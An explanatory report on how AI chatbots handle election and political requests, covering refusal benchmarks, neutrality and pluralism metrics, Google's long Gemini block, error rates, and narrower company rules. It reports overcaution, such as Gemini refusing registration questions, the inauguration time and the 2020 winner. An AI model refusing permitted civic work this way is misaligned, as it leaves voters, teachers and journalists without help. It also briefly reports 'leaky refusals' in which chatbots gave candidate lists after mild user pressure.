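Anthropic's election tests use the same idea. They include 300 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to deceive voters, and 300 legitimate ones about elections. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67 per cent of the harmful requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests and the worst possible score on the legitimate ones.

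### Asking for the model's own opinion

Some audits reward a model for declining to take a side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on seven chatbots' responses to two political quizzes, in which respondents rate their agreement with statements on subjects such as globalisation and abortion. If a chatbot declined, the researchers reminded it up to five times to choose an option. Most chose one after one or two reminders, but Gemini refused throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary.

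Brookings counted these refusals as safeguards that worked. In Anthropic's audit, from about the same time, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3 per cent of political prompts. The results are compatible because the quizzes asked for the model's own preferences, while most of Anthropic's paired prompts asked it to do some work for the user, which it can do for either side without stating a preference.

Vetto's benchmark for the 2026 Brazilian election gives a model credit for declining to endorse a candidate when a user presses it to. It separately checks the model's reason for declining, and gives credit for a principled reason but not for merely pointing out that the topic is sensitive.

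Other researchers do not allow silence. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the design studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

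The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) offers some support for that objection. In the last days before the November elections, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But when ChatGPT could use its memory of past conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

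Forcing a model to choose can reveal a preference that users rarely see so bluntly. This does not show that the model would treat users unfairly. When a model refuses to endorse anyone, the rest of its answer may still be unbalanced.

### Counting the views in an answer

Measures of viewpoint diversity count what an answer contains, so a refusal cannot score well on them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term "Overton pluralism" for a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

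*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the idea into two fractions. Coverage is the share of the views people actually support that appear in the answer. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually support. If H is the set of views with human support and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

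Suppose people hold four views on nuclear power: build more plants, keep the existing ones, close them gradually or close them now. An answer that presents two of these, plus one that nobody holds, has 50 per cent coverage and 67 per cent validity. A refusal contains no views, so its coverage is zero and its validity, zero divided by zero, is undefined.

Coverage also ranks one-sided advocacy above silence. An answer that argues only for closing the plants immediately covers one view in four and scores 25 per cent, while a refusal scores zero. Someone who wants information might agree with that ranking, but someone worried about manipulation would not. Audits that score coverage should therefore also measure balance, just as those that score even-handedness should also report how often the model refuses.

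In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced the OvertonScore, a benchmark for how well models cover different views, with a study of 1,208 people. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), they found a moderate negative correlation between the OvertonScore and political neutrality, so models rated as more neutral tended to cover fewer views. The correlation does not show why, but it is a reason not to treat a bland answer as a complete one.

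*POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) maps the range of political positions that a model will express. Across 27 models, this range covered between 1 and 67 per cent of the possible positions, and only seven models covered more than half. A model can therefore take positions near the centre by default and still be unable to help people whose views are far from it.

### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ask people on each side what they think of an answer. They object that the OvertonScore always improves when an answer adds another view, even though longer answers are harder to read and including one group's view may reduce another group's approval. They propose maximum equal approval instead.

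Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer on the two sides of an issue. Stray and colleagues first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval:

y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

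The order of the steps matters because the first step removes any answer that both sides like less than another available answer, even if the two sides rate it equally. Suppose a refusal gets an approval of 0.30 from each side, a balanced answer gets 0.68 and 0.69, and a partisan answer gets 0.74 and 0.48. The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so the refusal is not on the frontier and the first step removes it. The next step chooses the balanced answer because its gap is much smaller than the partisan answer's.

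The 0.30 in this example is invented, but the other figures are averages from the study. Stray and colleagues took 200 questions about 20 disputed American issues from Reddit and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. Stray and colleagues converted the ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.75 means "agree".

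The balanced answers averaged 0.68 among participants on the conservative side and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. They achieved maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, while no other type of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. GPT's default answers were less even, at 0.60 and 0.72. Grok's defaults averaged 0.60 and 0.61, so a score based on the gap alone would have ranked them equal to the balanced answers, although both sides liked them less. Grok's defaults reached the frontier on only 5 per cent of the issues, compared with 85 per cent for the balanced answers.

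Participants' approval of answers from their own side averaged about 0.75, and their approval of balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to participants who disapproved of including the other side at all, such as one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

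None of the eight answers was a refusal. Stray and colleagues mention refusal only as an example of a response that could have no slant and still fail to maximise approval. Participants praised the one-sided answers for engaging with controversial topics instead of refusing, which suggests that many would have disliked a refusal. Abortion is the hardest case to predict, because conservatives who objected to reading the other side's argument might have preferred a polite refusal or might have resented it more. Adding a refusal as a ninth answer would settle this with fairly little extra work.

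People may also approve of an inaccurate answer because it flatters them. Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values, so their study does not show how to handle a dispute about whether a vaccine works. But unlike audits that compare only left and right, their method defines the sides separately for each issue. This is an advantage because on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, people's positions had little to do with whether they were otherwise liberal or conservative.

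Silence scores better in studies that ask people only about slant. Stanford's business school describes one in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left. A model that declined all 30 questions might have seemed to lean neither way.

### Federal rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 the White House gave AI companies a financial reason to care about such scores. Brookings reports that an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sought to limit federal agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In December, after its 20 November deadline, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies how to buy such models.

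A model that refused every political question might seem neutral under the order, but it would hardly be truth-seeking. An agency could not use it, for example, to summarize the evidence on immigration and wages. On this reading, the truth-seeking requirement limits how far a supplier can rely on refusing to answer.

The order's definition of bias, however, gives suppliers a reason to have their models avoid some subjects. Brookings notes that the definition includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and Axios observes that it points towards the government's own position on disputed issues. A supplier could therefore worry about a model that explained what people mean by systemic racism and then set out the objections, even if people on both sides approved of the answer. Refusing the subject would be safer, and refusing arguments from both sides would also look even-handed.

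The order applies only to what the government buys. But Stray and colleagues report that AI companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality evaluations, and people outside government may use the same models. Brookings was not aware of any industry-wide evaluation. Until there is one, companies can choose their own measures, including ones that do not penalise refusing both sides.

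## What blocking costs voters, teachers and journalists

A refusal rate measures how often a product blocks requests, but what people lose depends on what they wanted and whether they can get it elsewhere. The most important losses are in civic use, meaning the use of a tool to learn about, discuss, teach, report on or take part in public affairs. Blocking also prevents some harm, because chatbots still get election facts wrong and can change people's minds.

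### How many voters ask chatbots about politics

Only a minority of voters ask chatbots about politics, but the total number of questions is large. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered American voters, in which 15 per cent said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so. Research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm put the total at 650,000 political questions a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*.

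Direct requests for voting advice are rarer. Anthropic told the broadcaster NPR that they appeared in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Many more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. About 60 per cent of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. A block on a search engine's AI can therefore affect people who never chose to ask an AI anything.

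### Six kinds of request and their substitutes

A voter might ask, "I moved to Phoenix last week. Can I still register here?" If a chatbot blocks the question, someone who reads English well loses a few minutes, because election offices publish the answer free. Someone who needs Spanish may lose more. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that when AI products answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15 per cent of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

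Another voter might ask which candidate for mayor wants to build more flats. Newspapers and voter guides make that kind of comparison in a presidential race, but in a race with little news coverage there may be nothing to read. A block on candidates hurts voters most in these small races. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, had this problem with a school board election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked a chatbot which candidates matched him best. Without the chatbot, he would have had to watch the video.

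A teacher might ask a chatbot for the best arguments for and against legal abortion, at equal length, for a class of 16-year-olds. If it refuses, the teacher loses an evening at most, because textbooks and debating guides cover abortion. Neither would help with a dispute that began last week in the pupils' own town. It is hard to say how much pupils would gain from a chatbot's help. The nearest research concerns adults. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot that discusses ballot measures and asks users what would change their minds. Its makers are still testing whether people understand the measures better after using it.

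A reporter might upload two years of council minutes and ask for every vote one councillor cast on housing. A filter on politicians' names would block that request, even though the reporter isn't asking for an opinion. A large newsroom can give the job to a researcher, or have a programmer use the developer interface, which lets software send requests straight to the model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements more strictly than the developer interfaces. A freelance reporter or a small campaign without technical staff, using the ordinary website, therefore gets the stricter moderation.

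Satire depends on names and faces. Someone might ask for a picture of the prime minister as a weather presenter, promising sunshine while the studio floods. A professional cartoonist can draw it by hand, but most people can't, so a block like Midjourney's stops them from making the joke. Jokes about foreign rulers may be at particular risk. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that chatbots' responses could extend "the long arm of restrictive governments" to people in free countries, according to PBS. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models had absorbed biases from their training data or that companies had weighed their legal risks.

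The last kind of request is for help with writing, such as "Turn my notes into a one-page letter asking my councillor to keep the library open", or a request to turn the same notes into a leaflet. Parties and established charities employ people to write these, but residents who write badly or in a second language often have nobody to ask. They know what they want to say and can check the draft against it, so the risk of factual errors is a weaker reason to refuse them than to refuse someone asking when a deadline is.

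### Google's restriction on Gemini

Google's block on political requests was probably the longest-running in a major chatbot. In December 2023, Google announced in *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that it would limit which election questions its AI search feature and its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, would answer. It said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

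By March 2024 Google was applying the restriction in countries around the world with upcoming elections. The news site TechCrunch found that asking Gemini about a party, candidate or politician produced a fixed message saying that it was still learning how to answer and suggesting Google Search. Some misspelled questions got through, so the filter probably relied at least partly on matching words.

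Google also had reason to fear governments. In February an Indian minister had accused it of breaking the country's internet rules after Gemini gave a critical answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google had announced the restriction two months earlier, so the dispute can't have caused it, but the dispute would have discouraged Google from making exceptions.

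The restriction soon covered simple factual questions. Tech Monitor got the same fixed message when it asked how to register to vote in Britain as when it asked whether Biden should win a second term. Later in 2024 Google extended the restriction to more of its AI products, and MediaPost's *Google Places Further Restrictions On GenAI Products Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2024) lists candidates, voting processes and election results among the restricted subjects. Gemini could also be one-sided. According to 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine*, it would say where Israel was but not where Palestine was, and 404 Media could not establish why.

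In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally. When asked about the attempted assassination, Gemini replied that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now". A Google spokesperson said that Gemini was "responding as intended" and that a link in the reply led to current search results, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024). Most people lost little, because they could follow the link. But the question was about a shooting rather than how to vote, and Gemini refused only because the victim was a candidate.

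The refusal didn't protect Google from accusations of bias either. Its search box had also failed to suggest the attempt on Trump when people began typing about assassinations, and some users accused the company of trying to influence the election. Google said that nobody had manually changed the suggestions.

Google kept the restriction in place after the election it was introduced for. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025) describes a test by the conservative Media Research Center on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Gemini refused to give the time, day or place of the ceremony, while ChatGPT and Grok gave all three. Gemini had been refusing questions about politicians for almost a year under Google's rule, which explains the result better than the defiance of Trump that the group saw in it.

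In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* found that Google had kept its restriction on political questions, while OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their models to handle them. Gemini also had trouble naming the current president and vice president, which Google blamed on confusion over Trump's non-consecutive terms. These mistakes gave some support to Google's caution, but they also showed that more than a year of refusals had not fixed the model's errors about politics.

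Gemini now answers many of the questions it used to refuse. Writing for Google in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) says that Gemini and the AI features in Search provide polling places, registration deadlines and live results, using official and press data. Google has also added limits on misleading election images. Gemini still avoids voting advice, and when NPR tested five chatbots before the midterms, it was the only one that never gave any test voter a list of candidates.

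### The winner of the 2020 election

On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms, Americans noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it referred people to official records. Katz (2026) reports in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that the Gemini app answered the same question correctly and gave the electoral vote.

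Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones, but that neither check covered the 2020 election or the 2022 Senate races. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, found that AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner by the next day.

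The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Google can check it. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, notes that people who connected through other countries, including Canada and France, got a straight answer, and that Google did not explain the difference. Molloy's best guess is that the checking step, which is meant to prevent wrong answers, failed and AI Mode then fell back on a refusal.

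AI Mode also treated both sides the same, formally, because it told people to look up the answer whether they asked if Biden had won in 2020 or if Trump had. But Biden won, and Trump still disputes it. Refusing both questions was not equally unhelpful to both sides, because it withheld the fact that would have corrected the false claim.

### Uneven refusals across products and languages

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits technology companies, found factual errors in 30 per cent of the answers Microsoft's Copilot gave to simple election questions. With a Dutch news programme, it also showed that chatbots would help plan disinformation campaigns. After these investigations and a request for information from the European Commission, Google and Microsoft added election refusals to their chatbots, according to AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024).

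AI Forensics then tested the new refusals. Gemini applied its election block 98 per cent of the time and Copilot 50 per cent, while the web version of ChatGPT showed no added election block. Stanusch and colleagues audited the same three chatbots and found that Copilot blocked far more questions in English than in German.

Because companies block different questions, any one company's block protects voters less. In 2024 someone whose question Gemini refused could ask ChatGPT instead and get an answer, right or wrong. Google wasn't responsible for that answer, but the voter was no safer from errors. People lost most if they didn't know that other chatbots would reply, or if they took the refusal to mean that their question was improper.

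More recent tests found that chatbots answered less often and less well in Spanish than in English. Gardner reports that 32 per cent of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55 per cent of the Spanish ones were.

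### Wrong answers and the case for blocking

The first argument for blocking is that chatbots make errors. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok did worst, at nearly 52 per cent.

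Forum AI's most quoted figure, that 90 per cent of the election answers failed, is less useful because it combines factual errors with bias and poor sourcing. An accurate answer can fail for citing a state-controlled website. Even the 36 per cent figure includes answers with one small mistake among many correct statements.

A test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good came closer to what voters need by asking seven AI products, word for word, the questions that people most often type into Google about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Gardner, the group's founder, reports that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

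Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar answers.

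Voters often can't recognise these errors, because they ask when they don't know the answer. PBS reported that in early 2024 four of five chatbots wrongly told testers that people in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election. The state had allowed registration on election day since 2019. An unregistered voter who believed the chatbots might stay at home, and a correction after election day would come too late. Gardner concludes that AI systems which can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them".

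Across all the test's questions, 5.1 per cent of the answers contained a clear factual error. If that rate held for the estimated 650,000 political questions people ask chatbots each week, about 33,000 of the answers would be clearly wrong. These mistakes would be harder to catch than a newspaper's, because each appears on one person's screen rather than in public, where a rival or an election official could see it and complain.

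A broad block is also harder to get around than a narrow one. In NPR's test, which used races in New York, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, such as one saying that the voter was "in a hurry", Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists to both a liberal and a conservative test voter. Researchers call refusals that give way like this "leaky refusals". None of the five chatbots gave a list to the independent test voter.

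This case for blocking is strong where a chatbot is often wrong, the question has a definite answer, and an official page gives that answer. It weakens as the models improve. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI in swing states. CyberScoop reports that 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained factual errors in 2025, and that neither product made any in the 2026 round, which covered three states. These results conflict less with the October figures than they seem to, since Claude and Copilot had produced three-quarters of the clear errors there.

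Blocking also leaves users' false beliefs uncorrected, because a chatbot that refuses a question can't refute the claim behind it. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions built on false claims about topics such as fraud in postal voting. All the models refuted the claims at high rates in English, and none endorsed them more than 4 per cent of the time.

### Persuasion and better-informed choices

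Besides getting facts wrong, a chatbot can change someone's mind. Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarises experiments in which political messages written by language models persuaded people about as well as messages written by ordinary people, on subjects such as tax and parental leave. In a larger project that tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. Further training and suitable instructions made the models more persuasive but less accurate.

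These results are a problem for a rule that allows facts and forbids advocacy. If factual claims are what persuade voters, a chatbot could influence them with an answer that looks purely informative, and those claims could be false. An operator can avoid this risk by refusing the whole subject.

Operators can partly address this concern by not training or instructing their models to persuade, since that is what made the most persuasive models in the results so effective. A block on one company's product doesn't stop a campaign from using another model to persuade people. Most people also hope that political debate will persuade through accurate facts, and the Carnegie Endowment treats persuasiveness as neither good nor bad in itself.

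One experiment found that voters benefited when an AI answered their political questions. Stanford researchers built an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, the guide's users said they were more likely to vote, felt less hostile towards the other party, and chose candidates who agreed more closely with them on policy, according to *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

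Choosing candidates who share one's views is a good sign of political knowledge, but not a direct measure of it. Intending to vote is also different from voting. The guide worked from a checked source, so a general chatbot might do worse. The comparison is still demanding, because the other voters could use newspapers, search engines or anything else. A rule that blocks candidates' names would have blocked the guide as well as the propaganda.

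### When no answer is better than a wrong one

A simple calculation helps to compare the harm from wrong answers with the harm from refusals. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, and q the share of blocked users who find no other source. Let W be the average harm of a wrong answer and N the average harm of having no answer. Answering then costs p × W for each user, and blocking costs q × N. Blocking is better when:

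W ÷ N > q ÷ p

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about voting rules. If 14 per cent of its answers are wrong, answering misinforms 140 of them. If 40 per cent of blocked users find no other source, blocking leaves 400 with no answer. The 14 per cent comes from the October test, but the 40 per cent is only an assumption. On these figures, blocking is better only if a wrong answer is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as no answer.

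The ratio could well be that high. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong answer loses their vote, but only one in three people who get no answer does, since the rest turn up anyway or happen to know the rule. W is then three times N. Answering loses 140 votes and blocking loses about 133, so blocking is slightly better.

However, that example treats every error as serious. If people lose votes only through the 5.9 per cent of answers that could mislead a voter, answering leads to 59 lost votes and blocking still leads to 133. The table shows how harmful a wrong answer must be, as a multiple of the harm from no answer, before blocking is better. The percentages across the top are all assumed.

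| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% find no other source | 40% find no other source | 70% find no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (could mislead a voter) | 1.7 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| 14% (any error on voting logistics) | 0.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 36% (any error on elections generally) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

A figure below 1 means that blocking is better even if a wrong answer does less harm than no answer. So a company has a good defence for blocking a question if it provides a link that nearly everyone follows to the right page. The defence is much weaker for questions about a school board race, where there may be no such page. Nobody seems to have measured the share of refused users who find the answer elsewhere, although a company could estimate it from how many people click the link.

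The calculation so far assumes that people who look elsewhere always find the right answer. If 5 per cent of them find a wrong one, blocking also leaves some people misinformed, and the threshold in the main example rises from 2.9 to about 3.6. It rises further if the refusal sends people to a less accurate chatbot. It also rises if users check the chatbot's answers against the official page, because they catch some of its errors.

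A higher error rate doesn't always strengthen the case for blocking, because the people who get worse answers from a chatbot may also have fewer other sources when it refuses. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 12 per cent of English answers and 18 per cent of Spanish ones were outdated or inaccurate. If 40 per cent of English speakers and 60 per cent of Spanish speakers would find no other source (again, both assumed), the threshold is about 3.3 in both languages.

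The threshold also differs between products and changes over time. With 40 per cent finding no other source, it would have been about 1.3 for Copilot when AI Forensics found errors in 30 per cent of its answers. Microsoft therefore had a strong case for blocking election questions then. The threshold is 4 for ChatGPT, which got one in ten answers wrong in October 2026. Blocking a kind of question prevents no misinformation if the product makes no errors on it, as in the latest swing-state tests.

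## Narrower rules for the same risks

A company can write a rule against a specific harm, such as a gruesome picture or a wrong deadline, without blocking political subjects or terms. Several AI companies took this approach before the American midterms of November 2026. Their rules also have drawbacks, and there is little evidence so far of how well they worked.

### Violent images

The demons that Copilot Designer drew for "pro choice" came from the model, so the best remedy was to fix the model. But that takes time, and Microsoft was using OpenAI's model. A quicker remedy is to check each finished picture with an image classifier and discard the violent ones. Users can then still ask for a picture of a pro-choice rally, and most of them will get one.

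Whether a classifier is good enough depends on how often the model produces gruesome pictures. Suppose people make 1,000 requests for "pro choice" pictures and 5 per cent of the results are gruesome. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the gruesome pictures and wrongly discards 1 per cent of the harmless ones lets through two or three gruesome pictures and loses about ten harmless ones. Blocking the phrase would lose all 950 harmless pictures.

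But Shane Jones had written that the product "routinely" produced alarming images for this prompt. If 60 per cent were gruesome, 30 would get past the same classifier. A company might then reasonably block the phrase until it had fixed the model. Classifiers also make mistakes that matter politically, such as discarding a picture of a bombed street that a teacher wanted for a lesson on a war.

### Deceptive images

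Two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to announce that requests for images that show election interference, or that may discourage voting, would now produce cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Someone who asks for masked men carrying off a ballot box gets a drawing, which a satirist can use and few people would mistake for a news photograph. OpenAI said it wanted to leave room for illustration and "social commentary".

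This restricts users much less than Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump, but the boundary is vague. A picture of a long queue outside a polling station could illustrate an article about underfunded elections or persuade people to stay at home. The rule also concerns what happens in the picture, so it does not by itself address a forged photograph of a candidate taking a bribe. A cartoon can still carry a false voting date. OpenAI says its ban on election interference applies to cartoons too, but it published no figures on how often the system catches the right requests.

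Google's limits on misleading election images are harder to assess, because Richardson did not explain which images count as misleading.

Labels don't block any images, so they barely restrict satirists and teachers. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark called SynthID, which Google developed, and a signed record of where the image came from. In a 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft said it attached similar records to all images from Designer and Copilot. But *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges people can remove these signals. Labels also don't help viewers who never check them.

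Brazil has a stricter rule that applies only briefly. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed election rules as well as judging disputes. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. The ban applies even to labelled content. The judge who drafted it wanted to prevent unwelcome surprises at the election's most critical point, when there is little time to correct a forgery.

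The limits are clear, but the ban covers obvious jokes as well as convincing fakes. Brazil's separate ban on deepfakes, which has no such time limit, is just as strict. In a case about a candidate whose campaign had faked endorsements from Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo, TSE (2026) held that the ban applied without proof that voters might be misled. Under a rule like this, judges don't have to guess what voters will believe, but some harmless material is forbidden.

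### Wrong voting information

For the midterms, the largest companies mostly tried to supply correct voting information instead of refusing to discuss it. Democracy Works, a non-profit, compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with help from state and local officials. OpenAI added this data to ChatGPT, with links to official pages, and used the Associated Press for live vote counts in the United States and Brazil. Google used the same two suppliers.

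Anthropic relied more on sending people to other sources. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude's website that directs people with questions about voting to Democracy Works' TurboVote service. Claude can also search the web. In a test with more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 started a search for 92 per cent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. They answered the rest, roughly 50 and 30 questions respectively, without searching.

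Starting a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the outside tests of October, Claude got far more voting questions wrong than ChatGPT did, though some of the tests bypassed Claude's website. ChatGPT's direct supply of data may explain part of the gap, but nobody seems to have tested ChatGPT with and without it. In August, CyberScoop still judged in *AI is getting better at election facts* that chatbots gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources did.

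These arrangements also make companies depend on their partners. Three of the largest chatbots now rely on Democracy Works in some way, so one mistake in its data could reach the users of all three. Partnerships can lapse as well. Bernard notes that the AI search company Perplexity opened an election page in November 2024 with data from the same two suppliers, but that it was no longer active by June 2026. Checks against outside data can also leave gaps, as Google's did for the 2020 presidential election.

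A public body can provide the service itself. The TSE runs ChatVote, an AI assistant on its website and in its app that answers questions about polling places, the electoral calendar and biometric registration. According to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026), the regional electoral courts can now add it to their own websites. ChatVote doesn't help voters who use neither these websites nor the app.

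Microsoft seems to have been slower to replace its block with narrower rules. In February 2025, more than three months after the American election, Copilot refused to give Windows Central basic information about the next French elections and referred the site to election authorities. Bernard found no updated election plan from Microsoft by June 2026. Copilot had begun to answer voting questions by October, but it still made many errors.

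### Mass campaign messaging

OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against any candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule blocks this use equally for every side. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for planning, translation, internal briefings and everyday writing. A volunteer could presumably use ChatGPT to translate a candidate's letter into Spanish, but not to generate 5,000 versions of it for different kinds of voter.

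The word "scaled" is hard to apply because OpenAI's announcement gives no number of messages. A single leaflet that a campaign prints 10,000 times might or might not count. Bernard also points out that OpenAI's formal policy is stricter and bans any use for political campaigning. A cautious campaign might obey the formal policy and give up help that OpenAI meant to allow, while a bolder rival uses that help.

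OpenAI also refuses to run political advertisements. This probably hurt campaigns less than Meta's ban did in Europe, because OpenAI only began showing advertisements in 2026 and no campaign had come to rely on them.

Anthropic restricts political content based on deception rather than volume. It forbids deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading claims about voting, but in its tests it treats requests for ordinary campaign material as legitimate. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every request in its main election test, and that Sonnet 4.6 did so for all but about one.

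The models did worse in simulated conversations in which someone set up an influence operation step by step, using invented people and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent, though these figures come from Anthropic's own tests. The company also monitors models in use, which should catch some of the failures.

A rule against deception is better for a small campaign, which can use the model to write to as many voters as it likes if it is honest about who is writing. The rule is weaker against a rich campaign that wants to flood voters with truthful but repetitive messages. Campaigns can also switch to a model with looser rules. According to Bernard, Grok's developer xAI had no clear election policies in June.

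### Advice on whom to vote for

A ban on recommending any candidate also treats all sides alike, but it still lets people use every name and slogan. For example, a voter can ask what each candidate would do about hospitals.

The best evidence for such a ban comes from the Netherlands. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that match voters to parties based on their views on a fixed set of issues. *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80 per cent.

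The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or three smaller parties, even to a voter whose positions matched one of those parties perfectly, according to University of Amsterdam (2025). The errors therefore moved voters towards two parties at the expense of the rest, rather than cancelling out across the electorate. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on companies to prevent such use.

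Dutch voters would have lost little from a refusal, because the matching websites are free and people can check how they work. Few people seem to want a chatbot's advice. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people, in which 10 per cent said they were likely to ask an AI for election advice and 77 per cent said they were unlikely to. Voters would lose more from a refusal in a small local race that no matching website covers.

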